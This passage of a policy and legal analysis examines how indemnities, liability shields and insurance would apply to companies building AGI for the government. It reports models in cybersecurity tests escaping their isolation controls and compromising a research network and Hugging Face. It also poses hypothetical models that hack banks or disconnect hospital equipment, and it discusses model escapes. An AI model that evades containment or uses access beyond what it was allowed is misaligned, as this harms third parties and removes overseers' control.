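| None | 0 | 20 in 10,000 | 4.0 | 1.2 | **0.12** | **0** |
| Inspections | 0.3 | 10 in 10,000 | 2.3 | **0.9** | 0.36 | 0.3 |
| Inspections and monitoring | 0.8 | 5 in 10,000 | **1.8** | 1.1 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| Inspections, monitoring and a second safety crew | 1.8 | 3 in 10,000 | 2.4 | 1.98 | 1.82 | 1.8 |

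Without an indemnity, the $3 billion company buys the monitoring system, which is also the best choice for the company and the town together. With a full indemnity, it would buy nothing, and an explosion would be four times as likely. The $600 million company would give up its inspections, which would double the risk. The $60 million company would take no precautions either way, so indemnifying it would only ensure that the town gets paid.

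An indemnified company may still be careful if an accident would cause it other losses. In this example, the inspections are worth buying if an explosion would also cost the company more than $300 million in future business, and the monitoring system is worth buying if that loss would exceed $1 billion. Losing its $6.1 million annual fee for Livermore for 20 years would cost the University of California $122 million, which is not enough to justify either precaution on financial grounds.

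The model cannot predict what an indemnified contractor will do if the government also reimburses its precautions, as it usually does at DOE plants.

#### Negligence and the decision to do the work

Companies with limited assets take more care under a negligence rule, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would require the monitoring system, the $600 million company can avoid liability by spending $0.8 million, which is less than the $0.9 million it would expect to lose by relying on inspections alone. The $60 million company would still take no precautions. The advantage also depends on whether injured people can prove what the company failed to do.

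Limited assets can also lead a company to take on work it should not do. In one of Shavell's examples, a utility with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million. If it had to insure against the full damage, the premium would make it consider the whole risk before building.

Insurance does less to improve care once the plant is running, unless the insurer can see what the utility is doing. An insurer can easily check whether a utility has installed a safety device and set the premium accordingly. But if the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, a fully insured utility has little financial reason to train them well. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reached a similar conclusion about laws that make companies buy insurance. The Soviet Union banned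 all liability insurance, apparently because it feared that insured people would take less care.

Like full insurance, a free indemnity gives the contractor less reason to take precautions. Because the contractor also pays no premium reflecting the danger of the work, it has no reason to turn down a project whose risks exceed its value. The government therefore has to judge whether the project is worth the risk and check the contractor's precautions itself.

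### What companies did when their liability changed

Companies seem to respond to liability. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied *United States v. Bestfoods*, a Supreme Court ruling that made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up toxic sites left by insolvent subsidiaries. Appeals courts in some parts of the country had already given parents this protection, so the ruling changed little there. Akey and Appel compared changes over time at plants in those areas with changes at plants whose parents gained new protection. This method, called difference-in-differences, helps avoid mistaking a nationwide trend for an effect of the ruling.

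Over the next five years, the plants with newly protected parents increased their toxic ground pollution by about 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution. Their output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution probably came from weaker controls. Most of the increase came from the subsidiaries in the worst financial condition. That fits Shavell's model, because a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary cannot pay.

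The *Bestfoods* study is good evidence that removing liability can reduce care, though the effect was modest. A full indemnity removes much more liability than *Bestfoods* did, so it could have a larger effect. But the companies in the study saved their own money by cutting pollution controls, whereas a contractor would not save its own money by cutting safety measures that the government reimburses.

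#### The Texas insurance requirement

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a 2001 Texas law that made oil and gas producers buy a bond, a form of insurance against environmental costs they might otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Insurers set the premiums based on a driller's safety record and ability to pay those costs, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

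The state applied the requirement as each company renewed its annual license, starting in March 2002. Among the smallest fifth of producers, the share leaving the industry rose from 16.5 percent in the previous year to 28.3 percent, according to Boomhower's online appendix. Among the largest fifth, it barely changed, from 7.0 to 7.1 percent.

The environmental record improved. Companies that left the industry abandoned 65 percent fewer unsealed wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25 percent per lease. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig. Using Louisiana as a comparison, Boomhower estimated that blowouts fell by 51 percent.

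The figures for violations and blowouts are less certain than the one for abandoned wells because they compare the years before and after June 2001, when the law passed, but companies did not have to comply until March 2002. Some companies may have prepared early, but something else could also have changed. Boomhower checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas adopted in 2001 and 2002 and found that most were procedural, so the insurance requirement is the most likely explanation.

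Part of the improvement came from bad operators leaving, and their production moved mostly to larger companies with better records. The large companies' own violation rate did not change meaningfully, probably because they already had enough assets to worry about liability. Insurance requirements may therefore do little to make a large defense contractor more careful. An indemnity could weaken its incentives more than a small company's, because the large contractor has more to lose without one.

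Liability can also push risky assets toward companies that cannot pay. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) describes a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be properly sealed than similar wells that had not been sold. Small buyers were especially unlikely to seal them. Some of these sales had a useful purpose, since a small company with lower costs can keep a well producing longer. A government that holds contractors liable would still need to stop them from moving the most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets.

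#### Reactor owners and lost revenue

A reactor owner can lose a lot of money in an accident even if someone else compensates the neighbors. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested whether such losses affect safety. Price-regulated utilities had sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Hausman compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

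*Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014) argues that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents. A company that sells power at market prices earns nothing from a reactor while it is shut down.

The evidence for an improvement is weak, however. Hausman noted that her estimates were imprecise because unsafe events are rare. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* reexamined the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns and corrected several problems with the earlier research. It found a much smaller effect from the sales, which was not statistically significant without the data from 2008 and 2009. Profit-seeking owners do not seem to have run reactors less safely, as some had feared, but it is uncertain whether they ran them more safely.

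Lost revenue also gives owners more reason to prevent accidents than to protect the public once one has started. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* cites a 2002 book by Kenneth Bergeron, who found that owners of reactors with small containment buildings had paid for expensive measures to make accidents less likely but were reluctant to improve the containment. Preventing a meltdown saves the owner's reactor, while a stronger containment building mostly protects other people, whose losses the owner largely does not have to cover under the Price-Anderson Act. The example comes from a critic of the industry, and the owners may also have had engineering reasons, but their choices are what one would expect from these incentives.

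None of these studies measured how an indemnity affects DOE contractors. That would be hard to do because since 1988 DOE has had to indemnify every contractor whose work carries nuclear risk, which leaves no similar group without an indemnity for comparison. Even contractors who signed during the 1987–88 lapse had an indemnity, though a weaker one.

### How much the Price-Anderson cap is worth

Estimates of the subsidy to commercial reactors are another way to judge how much the Act weakens their owners' incentives to be careful. The Congressional Budget Office defined the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full insurance and the premium for insurance up to the cap. In 2008 it estimated that the subsidy was probably less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new reactor.

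Other estimates have been much larger. *Subsidy To Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit* (1990), by the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell, put the subsidy at $22 million per reactor per year, according to a post on Daily Kos. The post says that two other economists, Heyes and Heyes, added missing terms to the calculation in 1998 and reduced the estimate about tenfold.

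The subsidy is hard to value mainly because nobody sells insurance for losses above the cap, so economists have to estimate how often such losses would occur. Suppose a reactor accident would do $100 billion of damage, about $83.7 billion above the present cap. If the chance is 1 in 1 million per year, the uncovered loss averages about $84,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it averages about $8.4 million. There have been too few serious accidents to tell which probability is closer, and the Union of Concerned Scientists considers the effect of industry changes on the subsidy difficult to predict.

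People also disagree about what counts as a subsidy. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes a later article in which Rothwell himself concluded that there had been "no direct subsidy" through the Act. He was referring to federal payments to accident victims, and the government had made none for commercial reactors. A company can still benefit from a promise to cover accident costs even if no payment has been needed yet, just as a driver would save on premiums if the government offered to pay for serious crashes.

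The cap may matter less for safety than these estimates suggest. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that a cap does little to encourage carelessness if it is well above what the company could pay, because bankruptcy would limit the company's losses anyway. This is a fair defense of the roughly $16 billion cap on the whole industry's liability, since few owners could pay that much alone.

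One concern about the Price-Anderson Act is that the company at fault for an accident pays no more per reactor than any other owner. Suppose a company with one reactor and $10 billion of other assets causes an accident that does $15 billion of damage. Without the Act, it could lose everything it has, but under the Act it would lose only its reactor and $165.9 million. Sharing the cost among reactor owners therefore reduces what this company would owe its neighbors much more than the cap on total liability does.

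For DOE contractors, the subsidy is the entire expected cost of harm to the public, and estimates for commercial reactors do not measure it.

### What nuclear insurers do

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that writes the liability policy for every large commercial reactor site, regularly sends specialized engineers to inspect the plants and gives the owners its reports and recommendations. Trout, who relies largely on 2022 research by J. E. Gudgel, explains that serious accidents are too rare for insurers to set prices from past claims, so they model how an accident could happen and use the results to set premiums.

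The premium alone probably gives an owner little reason to improve safety. The average premium for a single-reactor site is about $1.1 million a year, so even a 20 percent discount for a very safe plant would save only $220,000. The inspections may matter more, because a company needs the policy to operate a large reactor and so has good reason to satisfy its insurer.

The industry also inspects itself. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the utilities it covers, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute visits plants and shares the best practices it finds. In one case, a utility ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute took its concerns to the utility's board and the NRC. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

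Reactor owners have good reasons to accept this scrutiny. Another serious accident could turn the public against all of them, and each would have to help pay for the damage. Sharing the cost weakens a company's incentive to prevent its own accident, but it also gives competitors a reason to watch that company.

It is hard to tell how much of the nuclear industry's safety record is due to insurers, because the NRC inspects the same plants. Trout notes that observers have found the institute very effective, but its effectiveness also depends on the threat that regulators will step in if it fails.

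#### When the government insures its own contractors

This private monitoring largely disappears at a DOE plant. Without a private policy, a contractor with a poor record does not face a higher premium or risk losing coverage, and no insurer sends engineers to the plant to protect its own money. DOE can inspect the plant and fine the contractor, but its inspectors lose nothing if they miss a problem that later costs the Treasury $1 billion.

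Public inspectors can still improve safety if they have enough time and independence. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that commercial reactors whose operating licenses took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events, even after controlling for many other differences between reactors. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that careful review by a regulator can provide some of the safety benefits people expect from insurers.

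Military contractors with indemnities under Public Law 85-804 usually keep some private insurance. Insurers told GAO that they study a contractor's past claims and may charge more or offer less coverage if its losses are larger. This gives the contractor some reason to avoid accidents that its insurance would cover.

Insurance premiums give contractors only a limited incentive to be careful. A single policy generally covers a contractor's commercial and government work, so the premium may barely reflect the danger of one missile program. Insurers also consider government work less risky because the law already shields contractors. Premiums can rise for reasons unrelated to a contractor's safety, such as the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX or Russia's seizure of aircraft after it invaded Ukraine. One of the five large contractors that GAO interviewed insures itself through a company it owns,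 which is unlikely to be as tough on it as an outside insurer.

### Whether insurers can act as regulators

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers make their customers safer (reviewed in Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that an insurer does much the same work as a regulator, because it has to judge how dangerous an activity is and which precautions are worthwhile. Insurers have written safety codes, audited their customers, paid for research and lobbied for stricter laws. An insurer can also make a company pay the first part of any loss, or refuse to cover the company until it fixes a hazard.

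Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They pointed to insurers that underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged companies to avoid liability by complying superficially and hiding information. Competition can also discourage insurers from investing in safety. If one insurer spends $10 million on research that prevents accidents across an industry, its rivals will save money on claims without paying for the research.

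Both sides have examples, and each is probably right under different conditions. The Texas results support Ben-Shahar and Logue's view where insurers can check a company's record and some companies have too few assets to pay for their accidents. Insurers are much less able to make contractors careful when they cannot see the work, as with classified military programs.

Trout thinks insurers could do the most good where an accident would be catastrophic and mainly hurt people who are not the company's customers. Neighbors of a plant, unlike customers who are sold a dangerous product, cannot punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. Trout also argues that company founders tend to underestimate rare disasters. An annual premium would force them to take such risks into account.

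Trout applies this reasoning to companies building the most advanced AI systems. They may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, they are racing for market share, and safety research by one company benefits its competitors. He concludes that insurance could make these companies more careful, but that ordinary insurance markets are unlikely to do so without government intervention. He thinks a single specialized insurer covering a few developers would work best, because no rival insurers would benefit from its safety research. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

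A single insurer would have no rivals to benefit from its research, but it would also face less pressure to inspect well or price accurately. The reactor owners partly solve this by owning one of their insurers and sharing the cost of a large accident. An insurer of AI developers would also have to understand risks that the developers cannot yet measure reliably. If a developer were working on a classified government project, the insurer might not be able to inspect the work.

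## Which existing shields would protect an AGI contractor

If private insurers cannot inspect a classified AI project, the company running it will probably ask the government for protection. Congress and the courts designed the existing shields for other hazards, such as reactors, missiles and helicopters. A company building AGI for the government could use some of them, but the extent of its protection would depend heavily on how an accident happened.

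### Three accidents at an invented laboratory

Suppose the government owns a laboratory, its computers and the AI models built there, and a company runs the laboratory under a cost-reimbursement contract. The company has $500 million of its own and no insurance that covers AI.

In the first accident, a break-in, a government official tells the staff to disconnect a model from the internet. They leave it connected to finish a test, and it gets into several banks' computers and corrupts their records. A similar break-in has really happened, though nobody disobeyed an order. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models got past the controls isolating them during cybersecurity tests. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

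The second accident is a blackout. A model that runs part of an electricity grid passes every test in the contract, then shuts down working equipment during a heat wave. Nobody considered that failure when writing the specifications.

The third is a hospital shutdown. The company warns an agency in writing that a model built to block hackers sometimes disconnects medical equipment by mistake. The agency orders the company to deploy it anyway, and patients die when it disconnects their equipment.

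The table gives the likely answers under present law.

| Shield or remedy | Break-in | Blackout | Hospital shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | No | No | No |
| Public Law 85-804 indemnity | If the contract names the risk | If the contract names the risk | If the contract names the risk and the company is liable |
| Contractor's defense in court | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Probably |
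| Suit against the United States | Only if a federal employee broke a mandatory rule | Only if a federal employee broke a mandatory rule | Almost certainly barred |

The Price-Anderson Act covers only nuclear incidents, so it would not help the company, even if the laboratory stood on a Department of Energy (DOE) site, unless an AI accident caused a nuclear one. If the model disrupted a commercial reactor and caused a release of radiation, the Act would protect the AI company along with everyone else who might be liable, like the airline in the Senate's 1957 example. The reactor owners would then pay for damage caused by a company that had never contributed to their fund.

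### What an indemnity could cover

Even without a special indemnity, the standard clause for cost-reimbursement contracts would require the government to pay for harm caused by careless staff, until the appropriated money ran out. But if the laboratory's director had told the staff to ignore the containment order, the government could refuse to pay, leaving the banks to share the company's $500 million.

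An official could probably promise more under Public Law 85-804. GAO's examples of unusually hazardous risks are all physical, such as explosions and toxic releases, but the statute does not limit indemnities to physical dangers. The official would have to conclude that the indemnity helped the national defense, which would be easy for a military AGI project and harder for a laboratory that mostly did medical research.

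Coverage would then depend largely on how the contract defined the risk. If the contract named only "unauthorized access to outside computers," the indemnity would cover the break-in but not the blackout. A broader definition, such as "any harm caused by the model," would cover all three accidents but commit the government to unlimited payments for a risk that nobody can yet estimate.

The standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation is also poorly suited to some AI accidents. It covers outsiders' claims for death, injury, and lost, damaged or unusable property. A bank that could not use its computers would probably have a covered claim, but customers whose private records leaked might not, because they would have lost no property.

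Two other terms suit AI better. The indemnity continues after the contract ends, which would matter if a stolen copy of a model did harm years later. The company can also extend the indemnity to its subcontractors, such as a firm that supplies training data, if the government approves in writing.

No indemnity terms from the military's or DOE's contracts with AI companies are public. That is only weak evidence that no official has granted an indemnity, because GAO's count of indemnity requests stopped at fiscal 2022 and the Defense Department keeps no central list.

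### When staff ignore a containment order

The company would have almost no defense if the banks sued over the break-in. Like Fluor at Bagram, it would face a lawsuit over conduct that violated the government's instructions. It could argue that officials had tacitly approved the connection, but *Hencely* left the strength of that argument unclear.

Working in a government laboratory would not by itself protect the company from state tort law. In the Fluor case, the Supreme Court noted that states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as any private company unless Congress provides otherwise. It cited a Second World War case in which Pennsylvania enforced its milk prices against a dairy that supplied soldiers on a military base.

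The banks would have more trouble suing the United States. The staff worked for the company, so the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) would not cover their negligence. The banks would need to blame a federal employee, such as an inspector who saw that the model was still online. Their claim might survive if a rule required the inspector to cut the power, but probably not if the rule left the decision to the inspector's judgment.

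A foreign bank would be worse off because the FTCA excludes claims arising in a foreign country. A model with an internet connection can do damage anywhere, whereas an explosion at a rocket-fuel plant mostly hurts people nearby.

### Trained behavior and precise specifications

After the blackout, the company would probably rely on *Boyle*, which requires the government to have approved "reasonably precise specifications." That condition is hard to meet for a model's behavior because nobody writes the behavior down the way an engineer draws a helicopter hatch to show which way it opens. The developer chooses a large set of tasks and how to score them, and software adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well. The developer cannot read the finished numbers and list what the model will do in every situation.

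An official could approve the exact file containing those numbers. The file would be a very precise specification, but the official would have no way of knowing how it would affect the grid in a heat wave. Approving it would be much like stamping "approved" on a drawing without evaluating it, and that kind of approval did not protect General Dynamics after the Grayback deaths.

A contract could instead require certain results, such as a minimum score on a safety test. As in Scalia's air conditioner example, a company can usually meet that requirement and still take additional precautions, so a state law requiring those precautions would not conflict with the contract.

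#### The case for tests and deployment terms

The company's best reply is that *Boyle* protects the government's decisions, and officials can make detailed decisions about a model without understanding its numbers. They can decide which systems it may control, when a person must approve its actions, and how often it may make a mistake.

If the contract allows one wrongful shutdown per 100,000 decisions and the model makes a million decisions a day, officials should expect about 10 wrongful shutdowns a day. If they studied that figure and accepted it because the model prevented many more failures than it caused, a lawsuit over one of those routine errors would challenge their decision. The company should then have a defense, like the manufacturer in the earlier example of the lighter hatch.

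This argument works for errors that the tests measured and for deployment terms that officials set themselves. It does not work for the blackout, because the tests included no heat waves and no official had decided to accept that failure. A court would also have to ask whether the tested error rate still applied once the model was running a real grid. If it did not, the company might fail *Boyle*'s second condition, that the product conform to its specifications.

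The defense might also not apply because of the type of contract. *Boyle* involved the purchase of equipment, while a company running a laboratory mainly provides a service. The Defense Department said in 2008 that the defense did not cover service contracts. But Scalia had seen no reason to treat the two types differently, and the Supreme Court did not rule on the distinction in the Fluor case.

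Even without the *Boyle* defense, the company would be liable in most states only if the blackout's victims proved that it had been careless, for example by leaving extreme weather out of its own tests. If no reasonable developer would have anticipated the failure, the victims might recover nothing. A suit against the government over its choice of tests would probably fail too, since that choice usually involves policy judgment.

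### When the government orders a deployment after a warning

The company's position is much stronger after the hospital shutdown, because it had told the agency about the specific danger and officials had decided to go ahead. The patients' families would be suing over something the government had ordered, so the company could use *Boyle* and perhaps *Yearsley*, the 1940 case about the river dikes.

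An AGI contractor that followed an official's order would still need to show that the official had the legal power to give it. In Little v. Barreme (1804), a Navy captain was liable for seizing a Danish ship because his orders went beyond what Congress had authorized the President to do. A contractor that received an order of doubtful legality would therefore have good reason to ask the agency's lawyers for the order's legal basis before obeying.

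The families could not realistically sue the United States, because the discretionary function exception protects decisions like weighing the risk to hospitals against the threat from hackers. If the military had ordered the deployment as part of combat operations, the combatant activities exception might also apply. The families would probably recover nothing from anyone. An indemnity would not help them, because it pays only what the company owes.

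*Boyle*'s warning condition could encourage a company to send the agency a list of 5,000 possible failures, so that it can later point to whichever one occurs. Courts should give little weight to such a list if it hides the few failures that the company's tests had shown to be likely.

General alarm about AI should not count for much either. Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that researchers had not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models, but an official who read this would not learn from it that a particular model disconnects ventilators.

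### Orders under the Defense Production Act

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act might protect an AGI contractor. It bars damages for any act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with a rule, regulation or order issued under the Act, even if a court later finds that rule, regulation or order invalid. It does not cover following an ordinary instruction under a contract.

If the agency had used the Act to order the hospital deployment, the company would have a strong argument for immunity. The section would not cover the break-in, because the staff disobeyed the order. The blackout is harder to classify. If the government had used the Act to make the company build the grid model, the company could argue that the blackout resulted "indirectly" from compliance. On that reading, an order to build a model could excuse almost any careless choice made while building it.

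In *Hercules v. United States*, the Agent Orange manufacturers' case, the government argued for a much narrower reading, in which section 707 protects a company only from customers whose orders it delays to serve the government first. Under that reading, the families of hospital patients could sue as if the section did not exist. The Supreme Court did not decide the question. It held only that the section provides immunity, so a company that loses in court cannot use it to make the government pay the judgment. The section's broad wording favors the company, but the government's reading fits the Act's main purpose of giving defense orders priority.

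### Approved anti-terrorism technology

The SAFETY Act of 2002 protects sellers of technology that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has approved for preventing or responding to terrorism. Basic approval, called designation, caps the seller's liability from an attack at the amount of insurance DHS requires it to carry and bars punitive damages.

A higher level, called certification, makes courts presume that the seller has the government contractor defense. Plaintiffs can overcome that presumption only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in the information the seller gave DHS. The presumption also covers sales to private customers. Certification avoids much of the difficulty with precise specifications because DHS reviews the product before anyone is hurt, so the court does not have to reconstruct what an official approved.

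None of the three accidents would qualify, because nobody intended to cause harm. The Act would be more useful to an AI company whose approved software failed to stop a terrorist. Suppose DHS designates a filter that prevents people from using a model to design biological weapons, and requires $100 million of insurance. A terrorist gets past it, and the attack does $2 billion of damage. The victims could collect at most $100 million, or 5 percent of their losses, from the company for the filter's failure.

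Plaintiffs might instead sue over the model that helped design the weapon. It is unclear whether DHS's approval of the filter would protect the company from that claim. DHS could reduce the uncertainty by stating exactly what it had approved. It should be reluctant to include the model itself, since the filter is needed only because the model is dangerous.

### Senator Kelly's framework

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, released *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) on November 17, according to Targeted News Service. The plan claims that legal protections written for traditional weapons and military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail, even for risks the companies should have anticipated. According to the plan, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on quickly adopting commercial AI. The plan argues that AI is not subject to the procurement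 standards and independent testing required for weapons.

The plan does not name the protections or cite a case, but its description fits the defense in *Boyle*. Kelly is right that this defense can cover a flaw that a reasonable test would have found, but he goes too far if he means that AI companies already have this protection for most failures. They would first have to show that officials had approved the relevant behavior in enough detail, which could be difficult, as the blackout shows.

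His proposed remedy also covers less than his complaint. Defense contractors would have to disclose known risks, the limits of their testing, and serious incidents. They could face civil liability and penalties if they knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly disregarded warning signs, or misrepresented their systems. A company that carelessly skipped an obvious test might therefore not be liable under the plan.

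Other parts of the plan could strengthen the contractor's defense. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards with required safeguards for each level, and federal examiners inside the companies would check those safeguards as the models were built. This could catch problems early, but it would also create the kind of detailed record of government review that helped Boeing in the Chinook case. If Congress adopted the plan without saying whether an examiner's approval excuses the company, contractors would have a good argument that it does.

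## Proposals to indemnify or insure AI developers

Under existing law, an AGI contractor could not be sure which accidents it would have to pay for, and private insurance covers little of the risk. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of coverage, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies. Researchers have proposed several ways to fill this gap but disagree about how much of a catastrophe's cost the developer should bear. In 2026, AI companies and politicians also fought over whether developers should get any protection.

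### Strict liability with a cap

Trout proposes adapting the nuclear system to what he calls "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or whether the accident affected critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. The developer could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit the damage.

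Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could recover only from the developer, even if one of its customers had used the model carelessly. That would settle who is liable, a question with few precedents, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland 2026). Trout argues that the developer can usually prevent an accident more cheaply than the customer can, especially when the model acts largely on its own. Exclusive liability also reduces litigation and lets insurers commit all their capacity to the developer's policy.

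The comparison with nuclear power is weaker here because a reactor owner insures a plant it runs itself, while an AI developer may have little control over how customers use its model. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could discourage developers from releasing open-source models and push them into their customers' businesses. These objections matter less for a contractor that both builds and runs a model for the government.

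Trout thinks raising the cap much above about $200 billion would mostly make developers do less rather than take more care. He argues that bankruptcy limits a company's losses anyway, but this does not hold for a company worth over $1 trillion, which could lose far more than $200 billion if there were no cap.

Finding the insurance would be harder than setting the cap. CSIS reports that specialized AI policies offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and $200 billion is more than 600 times OpenAI's reported coverage.

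### A federal indemnity with a price

Trout expects the government to cover risks too large for insurers. He separately proposes requiring every developer to buy a federal indemnity for a fee based on its own risk. Suppose experts think a developer has a 2 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion accident. A fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million a year, and a safeguard that halved the chance would save the developer $50 million a year. Because the developer pays before any accident, the fee can reflect harm much larger than the developer's assets.

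There are too few past accidents to set the fee from claims, so the government would survey experts. It would include the developers' own staff, who know the most about the risk but also have the most reason to understate it. To encourage honesty, the survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer. Part of the score for an answer is

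log(share who gave the answer ÷ share the group predicted)

If the group predicts that 20 percent of the experts will choose "1 in 1,000" and 30 percent do, everyone who chose it gains points. If only 10 percent do, they lose points. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than other people think it is, so an honest answer should earn the best score on average.

The method rewards honest answers, but these cannot produce a good estimate if nobody knows how likely an accident is. A developer's employees might also agree to give low answers, since the company could save far more on its fee than any of them would earn from the survey.

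The fees would help pay for safety research that benefits the whole industry, through a formula that favors projects with several contributors. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would get $16 million, including $12 million from the fees. If one developer gave $4 million, the fees would add nothing.

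### CSIS's staged backstop

CSIS is more concerned about ordinary businesses that might stop using AI because they cannot insure it than about careless developers. One flaw in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. An insurer cannot spread that risk across its customers, as it does with car crashes, because the customers would all make claims at the same time.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop above private insurance and introduce it in stages. The backstop would cover catastrophic losses that insurers cannot absorb, on the model of the Price-Anderson Act and the federal program that shares insurers' losses from terrorism. CSIS also recommends a federal database of AI incidents, a working group of federal and state officials to address insurance exclusions, and licensed organizations to check whether companies' safety controls exist.

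CSIS considers the database the cheapest of these measures and says the others depend on it, because insurers have no good data on how often AI accidents happen or what they cost. Starting with the database is sensible. If Congress created the backstop first, it would be promising to pay for a risk that neither insurers nor the government could estimate, and companies would have less reason to help improve the estimates.

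A classified AGI project would fit this system badly, because its accidents might never appear in the database.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes using lawsuits over smaller accidents to make AI developers pay for the risk of much larger ones. When an accident could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the risk of harm too large for anyone to compensate.

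Suppose a model escapes from a laboratory and does $100 million of damage. If 1 in 1,000 such escapes would do $1 trillion of damage, each carries an expected catastrophic loss of $1 billion. The court would order the developer to pay for both, a total of $1.1 billion. Over many such escapes, the extra damages would add up to the expected cost of the catastrophe, and the developer would owe them while it could still pay and courts could still enforce the judgment.

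The break-in at Hugging Face shows why a court might want the power to award damages for the risk of a larger loss, and why that power would be hard to use. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that the incident did little economic damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of models could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. Ordinary damages would reflect only the small loss. Weil's method would add an amount for the larger risk, but Amodei was describing what more capable models might do later. A court would have to decide how close this break-in had come to a disaster, and the two sides' experts could easily give estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

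Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so legislatures would probably have to change that rule. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is ten times the compensation.

An indemnity could defeat the purpose of punitive damages. At Rocky Flats, the government was going to pay the punitive damages itself, and the Price-Anderson Act now bars such damages against indemnified contractors. Weil's proposal would make an AGI contractor more careful only if its contract excluded punitive damages from the indemnity.

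### What the AI companies asked for

The clearest request for protection from lawsuits was OpenAI's support for Illinois bill SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026 (PPC Land). The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Quartz, 2026). Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and the use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

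The proposed shield would protect a developer only after a very large accident. A careless developer could owe the full amount for $900 million of property damage but would owe nothing for $1.1 billion. The Price-Anderson Act also limits a company's liability, but it provides a fund for victims in exchange.

OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Weil told Munis that developers would get almost complete protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. He is right about the exchange, since the bill requires a safety plan but provides no way to enforce it.

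In September, Anthropic asked for a different kind of protection, a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," as reported in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026). Amodei wanted AI companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and he wrote that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He most likely meant a waiver of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Such a waiver would not stop an injured person from suing.

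Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's AI safety bill in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that it "preserves the role of state common law on liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Overriding those state laws could still have made some lawsuits harder to win, because victims often use a broken safety rule as evidence of negligence. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws.

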